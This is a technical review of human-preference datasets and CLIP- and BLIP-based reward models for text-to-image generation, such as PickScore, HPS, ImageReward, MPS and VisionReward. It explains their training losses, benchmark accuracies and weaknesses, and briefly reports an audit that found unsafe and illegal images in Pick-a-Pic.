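Pick-a-Pic's users explicitly agreed to have their prompts and choices published. But an open application also attracts people who want pornographic or illegal images. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing phrases from a list, banned users who generated unsafe content, and filtered the data again before release. They acknowledged that some unsafe images and prompts remained.

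Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, found child sexual abuse material in the first version of Pick-a-Pic. Their auditing method, Concept2Concept, uses an object detector to label what each image shows and then counts which labels occur together. They applied it to ten random samples of 1,000 rows, keeping the image the user had preferred in each row. Unexpected combinations of labels led them to the illegal images, as well as to pornography and sexualized images of women, girls and children.

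The phrase list had missed many of these because it checked only the prompts, which were harmless. "An asian woman", for example, had produced a sexualized image. The users' choices also don't clearly show what they wanted. The application shows a new image only after a choice, so a user faced with two sexualized images had to pick one, declare a tie or change the prompt. If the user picked one, the data counts it as the better image.

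Abdel Magid and colleagues sent the identifiers of the rows to the creators of Pick-a-Pic, who took the dataset offline. *Personalize at Test Time* still used the first version and *FestDPO* the second, both in autumn 2026. PickScore had already been trained on the choices, and removing the files doesn't change the model. The need for a fair comparison with earlier methods makes the dataset hard for researchers to give up. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 for this reason, even though it took the prompts for its user studies from HPD v2 to protect participants from violent and sexual images.

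The other datasets handled unsafe content differently. HPD v2 removed prompts that an automatic classifier scored as risky, then applied DALL·E 2's stricter safety checker. ImageReward kept some harmful images but made harmlessness one of the ranking criteria, so these images would usually lose. Training on the same image could therefore lower a reward model's score for such content if the image came from ImageReward and raise it if it came from Pick-a-Pic.

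Consent is less clear where researchers used existing material. HPD v1 and the Midjourney part of HPDv3 consist of choices that people made on Discord for their own purposes. For HPD v1, the researchers left out images based on users' uploads, which could have contained private information. HPDv3's terms of use prohibit commercial use. They also state that the dataset's creators don't own the photographs taken from the internet and will remove content on request.

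### Labels made by AI models

Some researchers replace human choices with the output of AI models, which is cheaper. *PrefGen* (2025) used AI agents with invented tastes as users, and used PickScore to label pairs of photographs and sketches for a test of how well the method worked on unfamiliar images. The paper treats PickScore as reliable here, but PickScore was trained on choices between generated images, so agreement with it on sketches is weak evidence about what people prefer.

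The label can also come from how the pair was made. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) took 25,096 real images from HPDv3 and kept the 10,475 most colourful. A generator then repainted the most eye-catching part of each image, usually making it worse, and the original was labelled as preferred. The researchers discarded pairs to which PickScore gave nearly equal scores, and from the remaining 4,041 they kept the 512 whose originals scored highest. The process took about 52 hours on one graphics card. Such labels are probably right most of the time, because the damage is deliberate, but they only teach a model to recognize that kind of damage. The final selection of pairs also depends on PickScore's scores.

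Another approach labels pairs by checking whether information survives translation between image and text. The reward model CycleReward was trained on pairs labelled this way, according to Abdel Magid and colleagues in *Bias at the End of the Score*. This method tests prompt faithfulness more than appeal. *PosterReward* (2026) used seven models, including HPSv3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, for a dataset of posters. It warns that the order in which a vision-language model receives several images can influence how it ranks them.

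AI models can also be used to filter human-labeled data. HPSv3 trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set of pairs, then used it to select human-labeled pairs from HPD v2 that were good enough to reuse. It took 250,000 of these for training.

None of these methods adds new information about what people like. A reward model trained on PickScore's labels learns PickScore's mistakes too, and a test that uses the same labels can't detect them.

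### Newer datasets

Image generators improve quickly, and the choices in older datasets concern flaws that are now less common. *DyCoRM* (2026) introduced a small dataset with newer images. It has 23,378 pairs of images, made from 4,876 prompts by 14 generators, including GPT-Image-1, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image. Each pair comes with about four specific criteria and people's judgments on them, so the data include some of the reasons for a choice.

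Voting websites like Arena can keep up with new generators because visitors vote continuously. Ban and colleagues used 5 million Arena votes, cast from April 2025 to June 2026 and covering more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, since an open website can't test its voters in advance. Alibaba's AI Arena, described in *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), relies on a smaller group of over 200 evaluators and reports a generator's result only after at least 10,000 comparisons. K-Sort Arena has people rank several images at once. According to *K-Sort Eval* (2026), about 1,800 votes there produced 10,800 pairwise comparisons, or six per vote.

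Other new datasets are meant for studying individual taste. *ImageGem* (2025) logged how 57,000 people used 242,000 customized generators between September 2023 and January 2025. As with HPD v1, people acted for their own reasons and researchers inferred their preferences later. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) returned to ratings of single images, collecting 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana, an average of 14 per image. Each participant rated about 365 images, enough to compare one person's taste with another's. Most older datasets don't allow this because they have only one judgment per pair or don't identify who made it.

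## How do CLIP-based reward models turn choices into a score?

Four reward models from 2023 came with the datasets described above. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward on the dataset of the same name, HPS v1 on HPD v1, and HPS v2 on HPD v2. For each, developers took a network that already matched images with text and trained it further on people's choices. They used CLIP for PickScore and both Human Preference Score (HPS) models, and a related network called BLIP for ImageReward.

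### PickScore

PickScore has the same two encoders as CLIP. The score of an image y for a prompt x is the inner product of their vectors times a number T:

s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

The inner product multiplies the two 1,024-number vectors number by number and adds up the results. Both vectors have a length of 1, so their inner product equals their cosine similarity. T is the temperature, a number that CLIP learned during training. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without T two scores could differ by at most 2, and the predicted chance of a choice could never exceed 88%. With T at 100, the highest value CLIP's training allows, scores of 21.0 and 20.5 correspond to cosines of 0.210 and 0.205, so very small differences in angle decide which image scores higher.

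The formula resembles the LAION predictor's weighted sum, except that the prompt's vector supplies the weights, so they change with the prompt.

To train PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues turned the scores of the two images in a pair into probabilities with a softmax:

p̂₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and p̂₂ = 1 − p̂₁

For two images this is the Bradley-Terry formula written differently. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a target p:

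L = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂)

The target is [1, 0] if the user chose the first image, [0, 1] if they chose the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. A term with a target of 0 counts as 0. Scores of 21.0 and 20.5 give predictions of 62% and 38%, and the loss then depends on the label:

| User's label | Target | Loss | What training does to the gap of 0.5 | Strength of the correction |
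|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | [1, 0] | 0.47 | Widens it | 0.38 |
| Tie | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.03 | Narrows it | 0.12 |
| Second image | [0, 1] | 0.97 | Narrows it, towards a reversal | 0.62 |

The slope of the loss determines the strength of the correction and equals the difference between the predicted probability and the target. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together, and the loss reaches zero only when they are equal.

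The loss also weights pairs by prompt frequency, as described earlier, so each pair from a prompt with 100 pairs counts a hundredth as much as a pair from a prompt with only one. Without the weights, the model could lower its loss considerably by learning what people liked for a few popular prompts.

Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large open version of CLIP, and trained it for 4,000 steps with 128 pairs per step. The run took under an hour on eight A100 graphics cards and covered 512,000 pairs, slightly less than one pass through the training set. The learning rate rose to a peak of 0.000003 over the first 500 steps and then fell steadily, so the parameters moved only a little from CLIP's. The researchers checked accuracy on the validation set every 100 steps and kept the best version. They didn't search for better settings, but suggested that a search might improve the results.

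They also tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one, which compares the chosen image with every other image in the batch, including those made for other prompts. With 128 pairs per step, only one of the 255 other images was made for the same prompt. The researchers expected this loss to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little downside, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set was only 65.2%, against 70.5% for PickScore. This is probably because most of the comparisons were about which image matched the prompt, which CLIP could already judge fairly well, and few were about which of two suitable images people preferred. PickScore's loss compares only images made for the same prompt. This makes the model better at predicting people's choices, but no longer directly trains it to reject an image of the wrong thing.

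### ImageReward

PickScore encodes the image without using the prompt, while ImageReward combines image and prompt earlier, during text encoding. ImageReward uses BLIP, whose image encoder produces a vector for each small patch of the image. BLIP's text encoder has 12 layers with cross-attention, which lets each word's vector take in information from the patches most relevant to it. In the panda example, the word "scientist" could draw on the patches that show the lab coat and the flask. A small output network then turns the combined features into one number. Unlike a cosine, this number has no fixed range, which partly explains why ImageReward's scores look so different from CLIP's.

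Cross-attention makes scoring slower. To score 100 images made from one prompt, ImageReward has to run its text encoder 100 times, while PickScore needs to run its text encoder only once.

Xu and colleagues used a ranking loss. For every pair in which the annotators ranked image i above image j, the loss is

L = −log σ(f(i) − f(j))

where f is the score of an image with its prompt and σ is the logistic function. For a pair with a winner, this is the same loss as PickScore's. But without training pairs for ties, ImageReward never learns directly that two images should have similar scores.

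Xu and colleagues found that the model quickly fitted the training pairs and then overfitted, learning details of those pairs that didn't help with new ones. The structure of the data probably contributed. About 50,000 images make up nearly 137,000 pairs, so the average image appears in five or six of them, and a large network can lower its loss by memorizing which images tend to win. To reduce overfitting, the researchers froze some of BLIP's layers, which keeps their parameters at the values from the original training. They tried different learning rates, batch sizes and proportions of frozen layers, and got the best accuracy with 70% of the transformer layers frozen.

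They also compared BLIP with CLIP as the starting point, adding a small output network to CLIP and training it in a similar way. The table shows pairwise accuracy on 6,399 test pairs:

| Training prompts | BLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.07% | not reported |
| 2,000 | 63.18% | not reported |
| 4,000 | 64.71% | 61.87% |
| 8,000 | 65.14% | 62.98% |

BLIP did slightly better with 1,000 prompts than CLIP did with 8,000. Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons, which are BLIP's cross-attention and its original training, which improved its set of captions by writing new ones and filtering out bad ones. Their baselines suggest that the original training mattered a lot. Before any training on preferences, plain cosine similarity, which doesn't use cross-attention, gave 57.8% for BLIP and 54.8% for CLIP. BLIP's lead was about 3 points before the preference training and 2.2 points after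 it.

### HPS v1, v2 and v2.1

HPS v1 was trained on the choices of Discord users, who picked one image from each set of two to four. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score*, trained a CLIP model, ViT-L/14, to raise the similarity between the prompt and the chosen image and lower it for the others. The score is 100 times the cosine similarity. A softmax converts the scores of two to four images into the probability that each is chosen. If four images score 21.0, 20.5, 20.5 and 20.0, the probabilities are 39%, 23%, 23% and 14%. The researchers also used these probabilities to select images for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, accepting the best of four only if its probability was above 50%.

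Overfitting was also a risk with 20,205 training choices, so the researchers trained only the last 10 layers of the image encoder and the last 6 of the text encoder, and went through the data once. CLIP's training used random crops, but a crop can remove a malformed hand or spoil a composition. HPS v1 instead shrinks the image until its longer side is 224 pixels and fills the remaining space with black, which keeps the whole image and its proportions. The model picked the user's choice in 43.5% of 5,000 test cases, compared with 32.9% for the original CLIP and 26.1% for random guessing.

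For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues switched to CLIP-H and to the much larger HPD v2. They trained more of the network, updating the last 20 image layers and the last 11 text layers. They used PickScore's loss without the target for ties, because every pair in HPD v2 has a winner. PickScore and HPS v2 are nearly the same model, with a shared starting network, scoring formula and loss, so when their scores disagree, the most likely cause is the data, including differences in how people were asked to choose.

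HPS v2.1 came out on 9 February 2024, the date piwheels' *hpsv2* (2023) gives for the matching software package. In their code repository, *HPS v2* (2023), Wu and colleagues explain only that it was "trained on higher quality datasets". Its scores span a much wider range than v2's. On the repository's benchmark, the average scores of 22 generators range from 23.55 to 27.86 with v2 and from 14.51 to 31.34 with v2.1. SDXL Base 0.9 scores 27.73 with v2 and 30.63 with v2.1. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing scores from the two versions, but their benchmark function uses v2 unless the user asks for v2.1, so a result labelled only "HPSv2" can be hard to interpret.

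### Appeal and prompt match in one number

Each of these models returns a single number, and it is not obvious how much of that number depends on the prompt. For the CLIP-type models, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a way to separate the parts. The text vectors of different prompts all point partly in the same direction. The researchers averaged the text vectors of a large set of prompts and rescaled the result to a length of 1, which gives a common direction V. They then split each prompt's vector into a multiple η of V and a remainder E⊥ at right angles to it. The score, leaving out T, becomes

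E_img(y) · E⊥(x) + η (E_img(y) · V)

The value in the second pair of brackets doesn't depend on the prompt, and η is positive, so this part of the score ranks images in the same order for every prompt, as an aesthetic predictor does. Liu and colleagues found that in PickScore and other preference models, this value was high for detailed, well-organized pictures and low for dull ones with large empty areas. In the original CLIP, η was smaller and the images with high values had no obvious quality in common. Training on preferences seems to have turned an accidental property of CLIP's vectors into a measure of general appeal.

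The researchers then tested how this affects matching by giving each model a long description and having it pick the matching image out of 5,000. PickScore ranked the right image first in 54.0% of cases and HPS v2 in 42.3%. Removing the common direction raised these results to 67.6% and 67.9%, so many of the errors had come from attractive images outscoring the correct one. The correction also nearly closed the 12-point gap between the two models, which fits HPD v2's instruction to put looks first. CLIP-H reached 85.8% after the same correction, so the preference training had also weakened the part of the score that measures the match.

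This matters less when the images all show roughly the right subject, as several images generated from one prompt usually do, because appeal is then a reasonable way to choose between them. Kirstain and colleagues compared the images that different scorers selected from sets of 100. The LAION predictor scored PickScore's selection above CLIP-H's for 68.5% of prompts, and CLIP-H scored PickScore's selection above the LAION predictor's for 90.5%. PickScore's selections thus reflected both appeal and fit to the prompt. The problem matters more for prompts whose details are hard to get right, such as the number of objects or their positions, because an attractive image with a wrong detail can get the highest score.

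### Counts, positions and attributes

Su and colleagues tested these details by having the model score each image against a correct description and an incorrect one, then counting how often the correct one scored higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| How the descriptions differ | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mentions something that isn't there | 89.9% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
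| Attributes of two objects are swapped | 71.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 83.9% |
| The same things in a different arrangement | 55.4% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Positions of objects | 48.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Number of objects (CV-Count) | 57.8% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Number of objects, up to ten (CountBench) | 82.6% | 73.8% | 79.9% | 63.4% |

All four models usually detect when an object is missing from the image, but their accuracy is close to chance when the right objects are there in the wrong places. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) attributes such failures to "bag-of-words encodings", vectors that record which things a text or image contains but not how they belong together. "A black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" contain the same things, so their vectors can be almost the same. CLIP learned such encodings because hardly any of the wrong texts in a training batch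 named the same objects in another arrangement, so recognizing the objects was nearly always enough to find the right text. *GenAI-Bench* adds that the preference datasets may contain too few prompts that depend on such relations.

Using a single vector per image makes the problem harder to fix. The image encoder has no access to the prompt, so the vector's 1,024 numbers would have to represent every relation that a prompt might describe. But cross-attention isn't a complete solution either. ImageReward, which uses it, did much better than the other models on swapped attributes, hardly better on positions, and worst of all on CountBench.

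These tests may be somewhat unfair to reward models because they compare scores across two prompts, a comparison that preference training doesn't constrain. Some of PickScore's losses relative to CLIP could come from score shifts between prompts that would never affect a choice between two images for the same prompt. But this can't be the main explanation for the weakest results, because CLIP learned directly from comparisons between texts and is also near chance on positions and arrangements.

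### Long prompts and small details

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two of them mark the start and the end, which leaves room for roughly 50 to 60 English words. The software cuts off everything after that. If a prompt asks for a red scarf in a sentence beyond the limit, the prompt's vector contains no information about the scarf, so leaving it out of the image doesn't lower the score.

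CLIP also doesn't weigh all the text within the limit equally. According to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), most of the captions that trained CLIP were short, which favours simple descriptions of the main object. Training on longer captions helps less than one might expect, because they usually begin with a one-sentence summary. A model can match the image from the summary alone and learn little from the rest. Leaving out the summary during training improved retrieval with long texts.

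Liu and colleagues also tried splitting the description into sentences and averaging their vectors. Without further training, this lowered PickScore's retrieval accuracy from 54.0% to 31.8% and HPS v2's from 42.3% to 16.7%. They then trained a new model, Denscore, on Pick-a-Pic's choices, replacing the prompts with long generated captions and calculating the loss from the average over sentences. With the common direction removed, Denscore found the right image in 91.9% of cases, more than CLIP-H did, although it had the advantage of training on captions like those in the test. The weakness with long prompts therefore comes partly from the training data and loss, and a CLIP-type model can largely overcome it.

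Image resolution is a stricter limit. These CLIP models work with images of 224 × 224 pixels, so an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels loses about 95% of its pixels before scoring. The encoder then divides the smaller image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, each covering 64 × 64 pixels of the original. A panda's paw 128 pixels wide in the original would be two patches wide. The model may still detect that something is wrong with the paw, but a fused finger or a misspelled word in small type can disappear. More preference pairs can't solve this, because the detail is lost before the network processes the image. Wu and colleagues named resolution as a factor they had not studied in HPS v2.

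### Use in 2026

PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward remained in wide use in 2026, mostly as familiar measures that need little compute. In November 2026, Su and colleagues still described them as widely used, and included older reward models as baselines for best-of-n selection and fine-tuning. They also trained their own reward model on 119,765 pairs from the ImageReward data, which made up about three quarters of their training set. Successors have mostly replaced HPS v1, which Su and colleagues left out of their comparison.

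Researchers now usually use v2.1 of HPS v2 to compare generators. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses it as the metric for its *HPD-v2* benchmark. Researchers still use PickScore to label and filter preference pairs, as described earlier.

The models are also convenient for fine-tuning image generators. RE-N-Y's *Imscore* packages PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION predictor in fully differentiable form, so software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. A training algorithm can then use this information to adjust the generator directly towards higher scores.

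## Can preference be divided into separate qualities?

A single score doesn't show why an image lost. If PickScore gives the scientist panda 20.5 and the flawless one 21.0, a developer can't tell whether the melted paw, the lighting or something else explains the half-point difference. Someone who cares mainly about how well the image matches the prompt can't give that more weight in the score. Since late 2023, several groups have therefore asked annotators about separate qualities and trained models to predict each one. This assumes that people can judge the qualities separately, and that a model can combine the judgments into an overall preference.

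### One score per quality

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset, collected at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. The researchers started from 59,396 prompts, discarded the incoherent ones, and had GPT-4 write more for the rarer subjects, for a total of 66,389. They generated 607,541 images with nine models, about a third of them with Kuaishou's own model, KOLORS. Three annotators judged each of 918,315 pairs, scoring both images from 1 to 5 overall and for aesthetics, detail quality and semantic alignment (faithfulness to the prompt). Detail quality covers texture, blur, and malformed hands and faces.

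The reward model trained on these judgments, MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score), takes an image, a prompt and a list of words describing the quality to score. For aesthetics, the words are light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance and artistry. For prompt faithfulness, they are quantity, attributes, position, number and location. The overall score uses all 20 words from the three lists.

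MPS begins with CLIP-H's encoders and combines their outputs by cross-attention. Here, each image patch takes in information from the words of the prompt:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Q comes from the image patches, K and V come from the prompt's words, and d is the length of the vectors. M is the condition mask. To compute it, the model compares each word of the prompt with every word on the quality's list and averages the results. Prompt words whose average is below a threshold get −∞, and the others get 0. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so those words add nothing to the patch.

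One example from Zhang and colleagues is a prompt about an alpaca in a pink suit. Suppose that, for one patch, the values before masking are 2 for "alpaca", 1 for "pink" and 0 for "bright". Without a mask, the three words get 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. The aesthetics mask removes "alpaca", which leaves 73% for "pink" and 27% for "bright". When the researchers scored the prompt for faithfulness, the model's attention was concentrated on "pink suit", "inside" and "background". For detail, it was concentrated on things such as the alpaca and a machine.

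The words that the mask hides still have some effect on the final score, because MPS multiplies the masked result by CLIP's vector for the whole prompt. The researchers added this step because a short prompt may contain no words related to the quality.

The table shows pairwise accuracy on MHP's test pairs, in percent. Scorers that give only one number use it for all four columns.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt faithfulness | Detail |
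|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| PickScore's design, trained on MHP | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 57.5 |
| Four separately trained MPS models | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

On aesthetics and prompt faithfulness, MPS is only about a point better than the older tool made for each purpose. It contributes most on detail, which had no such tool. Adding the mask raised accuracy on detail from 58.8% to 85.2%, but much of that gain probably comes from giving the model any information about which quality to score. The separately trained models are a fairer comparison, and MPS beats them by 8 points on detail and by 3 to 4 on the other two.

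### Marking where the fault is

A low score for detail still doesn't show which part of the image is wrong. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, for which 27 annotators marked the faults in about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. They clicked on regions that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, then on the prompt words that the image got wrong. Finally, they rated each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, prompt faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. Annotators would click on the first panda's melted paw. For the second panda, they would click on the words "mad scientist" but not on the image, because there is no specific place in the image to mark something that is missing.

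Three people annotated each image. The work took about 3,000 hours, or just over three minutes per annotator for each image. All three gave the same score in about 25% of cases, and their scores were within one point of each other in about 85%. The annotators tended to mark faces and hands more than necessary, despite repeated feedback from the researchers.

Liang and colleagues then trained a network to predict all of this. It processes image patches and prompt words together in one transformer, so information can pass between them. Separate output layers produce a heatmap of implausible regions, another of mismatched regions, and the four scores. A text decoder also repeats the prompt, adding a suffix to each word that the image doesn't match. If the prompt describes a yellow cat and the image shows a black one, the suffix should appear on "yellow".

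On the test images, the predicted scores correlated with the human ones at 0.69 for plausibility, 0.60 for aesthetics, 0.58 overall and 0.47 for prompt faithfulness. PickScore reached only 0.01 for plausibility and 0.20 overall, but it was at a disadvantage because its scores aren't comparable between prompts. CLIP fine-tuned on the same data is a better baseline, and its correlations were between 0.35 and 0.40. The word predictions were less reliable. Annotators had also marked about 61% of the words the model marked, but the model found only 34% of the words they had marked.

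A heatmap that locates faults can also be used to repair them. Liang and colleagues turned the heatmap into a mask and had Muse, which had not generated the training images, redraw only the masked region. They also fine-tuned Muse on its own images with high predicted plausibility. On 100 new prompts, six annotators found the fine-tuned model's images more plausible than the original model's in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%.

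Later models add written reasons. *ImageDoctor* (2025) gave an AI model the human scores and an artifact heatmap, and asked it to explain each score as if it were the original evaluator. These explanations can be useful, but they are reconstructions that the annotators didn't write.

### Sixty questions with weights

In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided preference much further. They took 48,000 images in equal parts from ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, and trained annotators graded them on 18 scales. The scale for hands, for example, runs from serious errors to perfect. The researchers converted the grades into answers to 61 yes/no questions. Hands with minor errors get a "yes" for avoiding obvious errors and a "no" for being perfect. The team then fine-tuned CogVLM2, a vision-language model, to answer the questions, using a balanced selection of the resulting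 3 million answers.

The score is a weighted sum of the answers:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where xᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Xu, Huang and colleagues learned the weights by logistic regression on 44,000 human preference pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry model with R as the score. Far fewer pairs would have been enough. With weights learned from 200 pairs, accuracy on the HPD v2 test set was already 77.6%, and it stopped improving at 4,000 pairs.

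A "yes" is always meant to be the better answer, yet some weights came out negative because the answers overlap. The researchers set these to zero during training. Of the 60 questions in their published list, 27 ended up with a weight of zero. Some examples:

| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 0.297 | 2.354 |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.205 | 0.583 |
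| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.288 | 0.115 |
| Does the image avoid being blurry? | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Do the details avoid being very coarse? | 0.247 | 0 |
| Are the lighting and shadows very beautiful? | −0.055 | 0 |

The weight for prompt faithfulness is larger than all the other weights together, which add up to 2.24, but it probably overstates the influence of faithfulness. Faithfulness correlates with preference barely more than fragmentation does. Blur, coarseness and fragmentation often occur together, so the regression divides the weight among them, while faithfulness has only one question. The answer to that question also comes from VQAScore, an existing measure that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Two images rarely differ by a full point on it, so the full weight rarely applies.

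Suppose VQAScore gives the scientist panda 0.8 and the flawless panda 0.4. The scientist panda then leads by 0.4 × 2.354, or 0.94. If the flawless panda wins on all eight questions about clarity and colour, it gains back 0.41. The scientist panda still leads by 0.53, giving it a 63% chance of being preferred. Unlike with PickScore, a developer can see where each part of the difference comes from.

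The explanation is reliable only if the answers are accurate, though. VisionReward was right only 26% of the time when asked whether hands were essentially correct. That question has a weight of zero, so the mistakes don't affect the score, but they would mislead anyone using the answers to diagnose a generator.

### Separating the prompt from the picture

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that models built on CLIP and BLIP give rich, detailed images scores that are too low. They divide the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the prompt, I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t). They then approximate the CLIP score as

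I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

If the prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain image shows exactly those, the score is 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. An image that shows the same 4 units plus 5 units of extra detail scores 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67, although it represents the prompt just as fully. The formula illustrates how a cosine behaves but isn't derived from how CLIP works.

Their alternative uses two scores. The ICT (Image-Contained-Text) score measures how much of the prompt the image shows. Its training target is CLIP similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1, so once an image matches well enough, extra detail can't lower the target. The HP (High-Preference) score uses only the image and is meant to capture its appeal. Multiplying the two gives a combined score, ICT-HP.

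For training, Ba and colleagues took pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and added a third image to each. A language model enriched the prompt, and a newer generator made the image from the enriched prompt. The 360,000 new images form the Pick-High dataset. The researchers assumed that the new image was always the best of the three, so its ICT target is always 1 and HP is trained to rank it first. The table shows what percentage of the time different scorers agreed with the resulting order.

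| Scorer | Chosen image above rejected image (users' choices) | New image above chosen image (assumed) | New image above rejected image (assumed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT-HP | 66.4 | 100 | 100 | 88.8 |

ICT-HP's lead of nearly 10 points over PickScore comes entirely from comparisons that no person made. A perfect result on these may only mean that the model recognizes images from the newer generators. On the users' real choices, ICT-HP scores 8 points lower than PickScore. The results also don't support the claim that PickScore undervalues rich images, since PickScore usually ranked the new image first. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that PickScore favours detailed images whatever the prompt. CLIP, at 52.8%, is a better example of a model that undervalues rich images.

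The HP score was more successful as a target for fine-tuning. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo fine-tuned with HP to the original version in 70.9% of cases and to a version fine-tuned with PickScore in 61.7%.

### Are the qualities really separate?

People who like an image overall may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call the halo effect. In MHP and RichHF-18K, the same person rated all the qualities of an image. A correlation between the ratings of two qualities could therefore arise because good generators do well on both or because the rater didn't judge them separately. Having a different person rate each quality would help distinguish these explanations.

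The qualities are clearly related, but some more closely than others. In the MHP results above, PickScore's design predicted overall preference with 70.7% accuracy but detail with only 57.5%, so detail seems to vary fairly independently there. VisionReward's scores are more closely related. Xu, Huang and colleagues generated eight images for each of 63,165 prompts and looked for pairs in which one image was at least as good as the other on all five groups of questions. Of about 1.77 million possible pairs, 760,000 (43%) qualified. Only about 6% would qualify if the five scores were unrelated and never tied, though ties explain part of the difference.

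In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2026), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators, both overall and on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and object adherence (whether the requested objects are present). Overall preference correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, and its correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. Raters' judgments of anatomy and artifacts were related, as were their judgments of composition and object adherence.

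Two multimodal models from 2024 showed a different pattern. GPT-4o's ratings of the attributes were almost unrelated to one another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rating depended heavily on object adherence. Yet GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models can match people's overall ratings while using the attributes differently. This is plausible, but random errors in the models' ratings would also weaken the correlations between attributes, and a halo effect would strengthen them in people's ratings. Only one person rated each pair, so the data aren't enough to determine how much each of these contributes.

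Simpler tests give more direct evidence that the models judged some attributes badly. Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered human bodies from a 3D model, half of them with impossible joint positions. A human evaluator classified 78% of them correctly, while GPT-4o and Claude got about 52% (chance is 50%). The models often rejected normal but dynamic poses, such as kicking a ball. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help, and a model fine-tuned for the task reached only 58%. GPT-4o did better at judging whether objects were in the right direction from each other, scoring 75% against the human evaluator's 99%.

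### Who decides what matters most?

VisionReward gives prompt faithfulness its largest weight, but Parthasarathy and colleagues found object adherence to be the attribute least related to overall preference. The two attributes aren't identical, and the two studies used different images. VisionReward's weights were learned from images made by older generators, which often left out things the prompt asked for. The 14 newer generators in the Parthasarathy study probably drew the right objects in most cases, so object adherence seldom decided which image people preferred. A learned weight therefore depends on which faults are common in the training pairs, and can become outdated as generators improve.

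The weight given to each quality also depends on the instructions that annotators followed. VisionReward learned its weights from HPD v2, whose annotators put looks first, and from ImageReward, whose annotators put fidelity and harmlessness first. Using a larger share of either dataset would change the weights.

The importance of each quality also depends on what the image is for. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who wants realistic owls for a presentation but less realistic ones for a T-shirt. The annotation guidelines for *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge in generated images, avoid fixed weights for this reason. When a task depends on facts, a central error can outweigh the image's visual appeal, while in a more open task, visual appeal can partly make up for a small error. Ban and colleagues also list prompt match,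 text quality and general quality separately in their instructions for an AI judge, but they leave it to the judge to combine them into a score from 1 to 6.

Xu, Huang and colleagues avoid part of the problem when they use VisionReward for fine-tuning. They train only on pairs in which one image is at least as good as the other on every group of questions, so the generator doesn't learn to do worse on one group to improve on another. Weights still matter within each group, and they leave out pairs that involve a trade-off between groups.

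### Do the parts predict the choice better?

There is little evidence so far that separate scores improve the prediction of overall preference, though they can still be worthwhile for diagnosis. In MPS, adding cross-attention to PickScore's design raised overall accuracy on MHP from 70.7% to 74.1%, and adding the mask raised it by only another 0.1 points. VisionReward scored 81.7% on the HPD v2 test set, slightly below the 83.3% of HPS v2, which had trained on HPD v2's much larger training set. On 500 newer pairs, VisionReward scored 59.5% and PickScore 57.6%, a difference within the margin of error for so few pairs.

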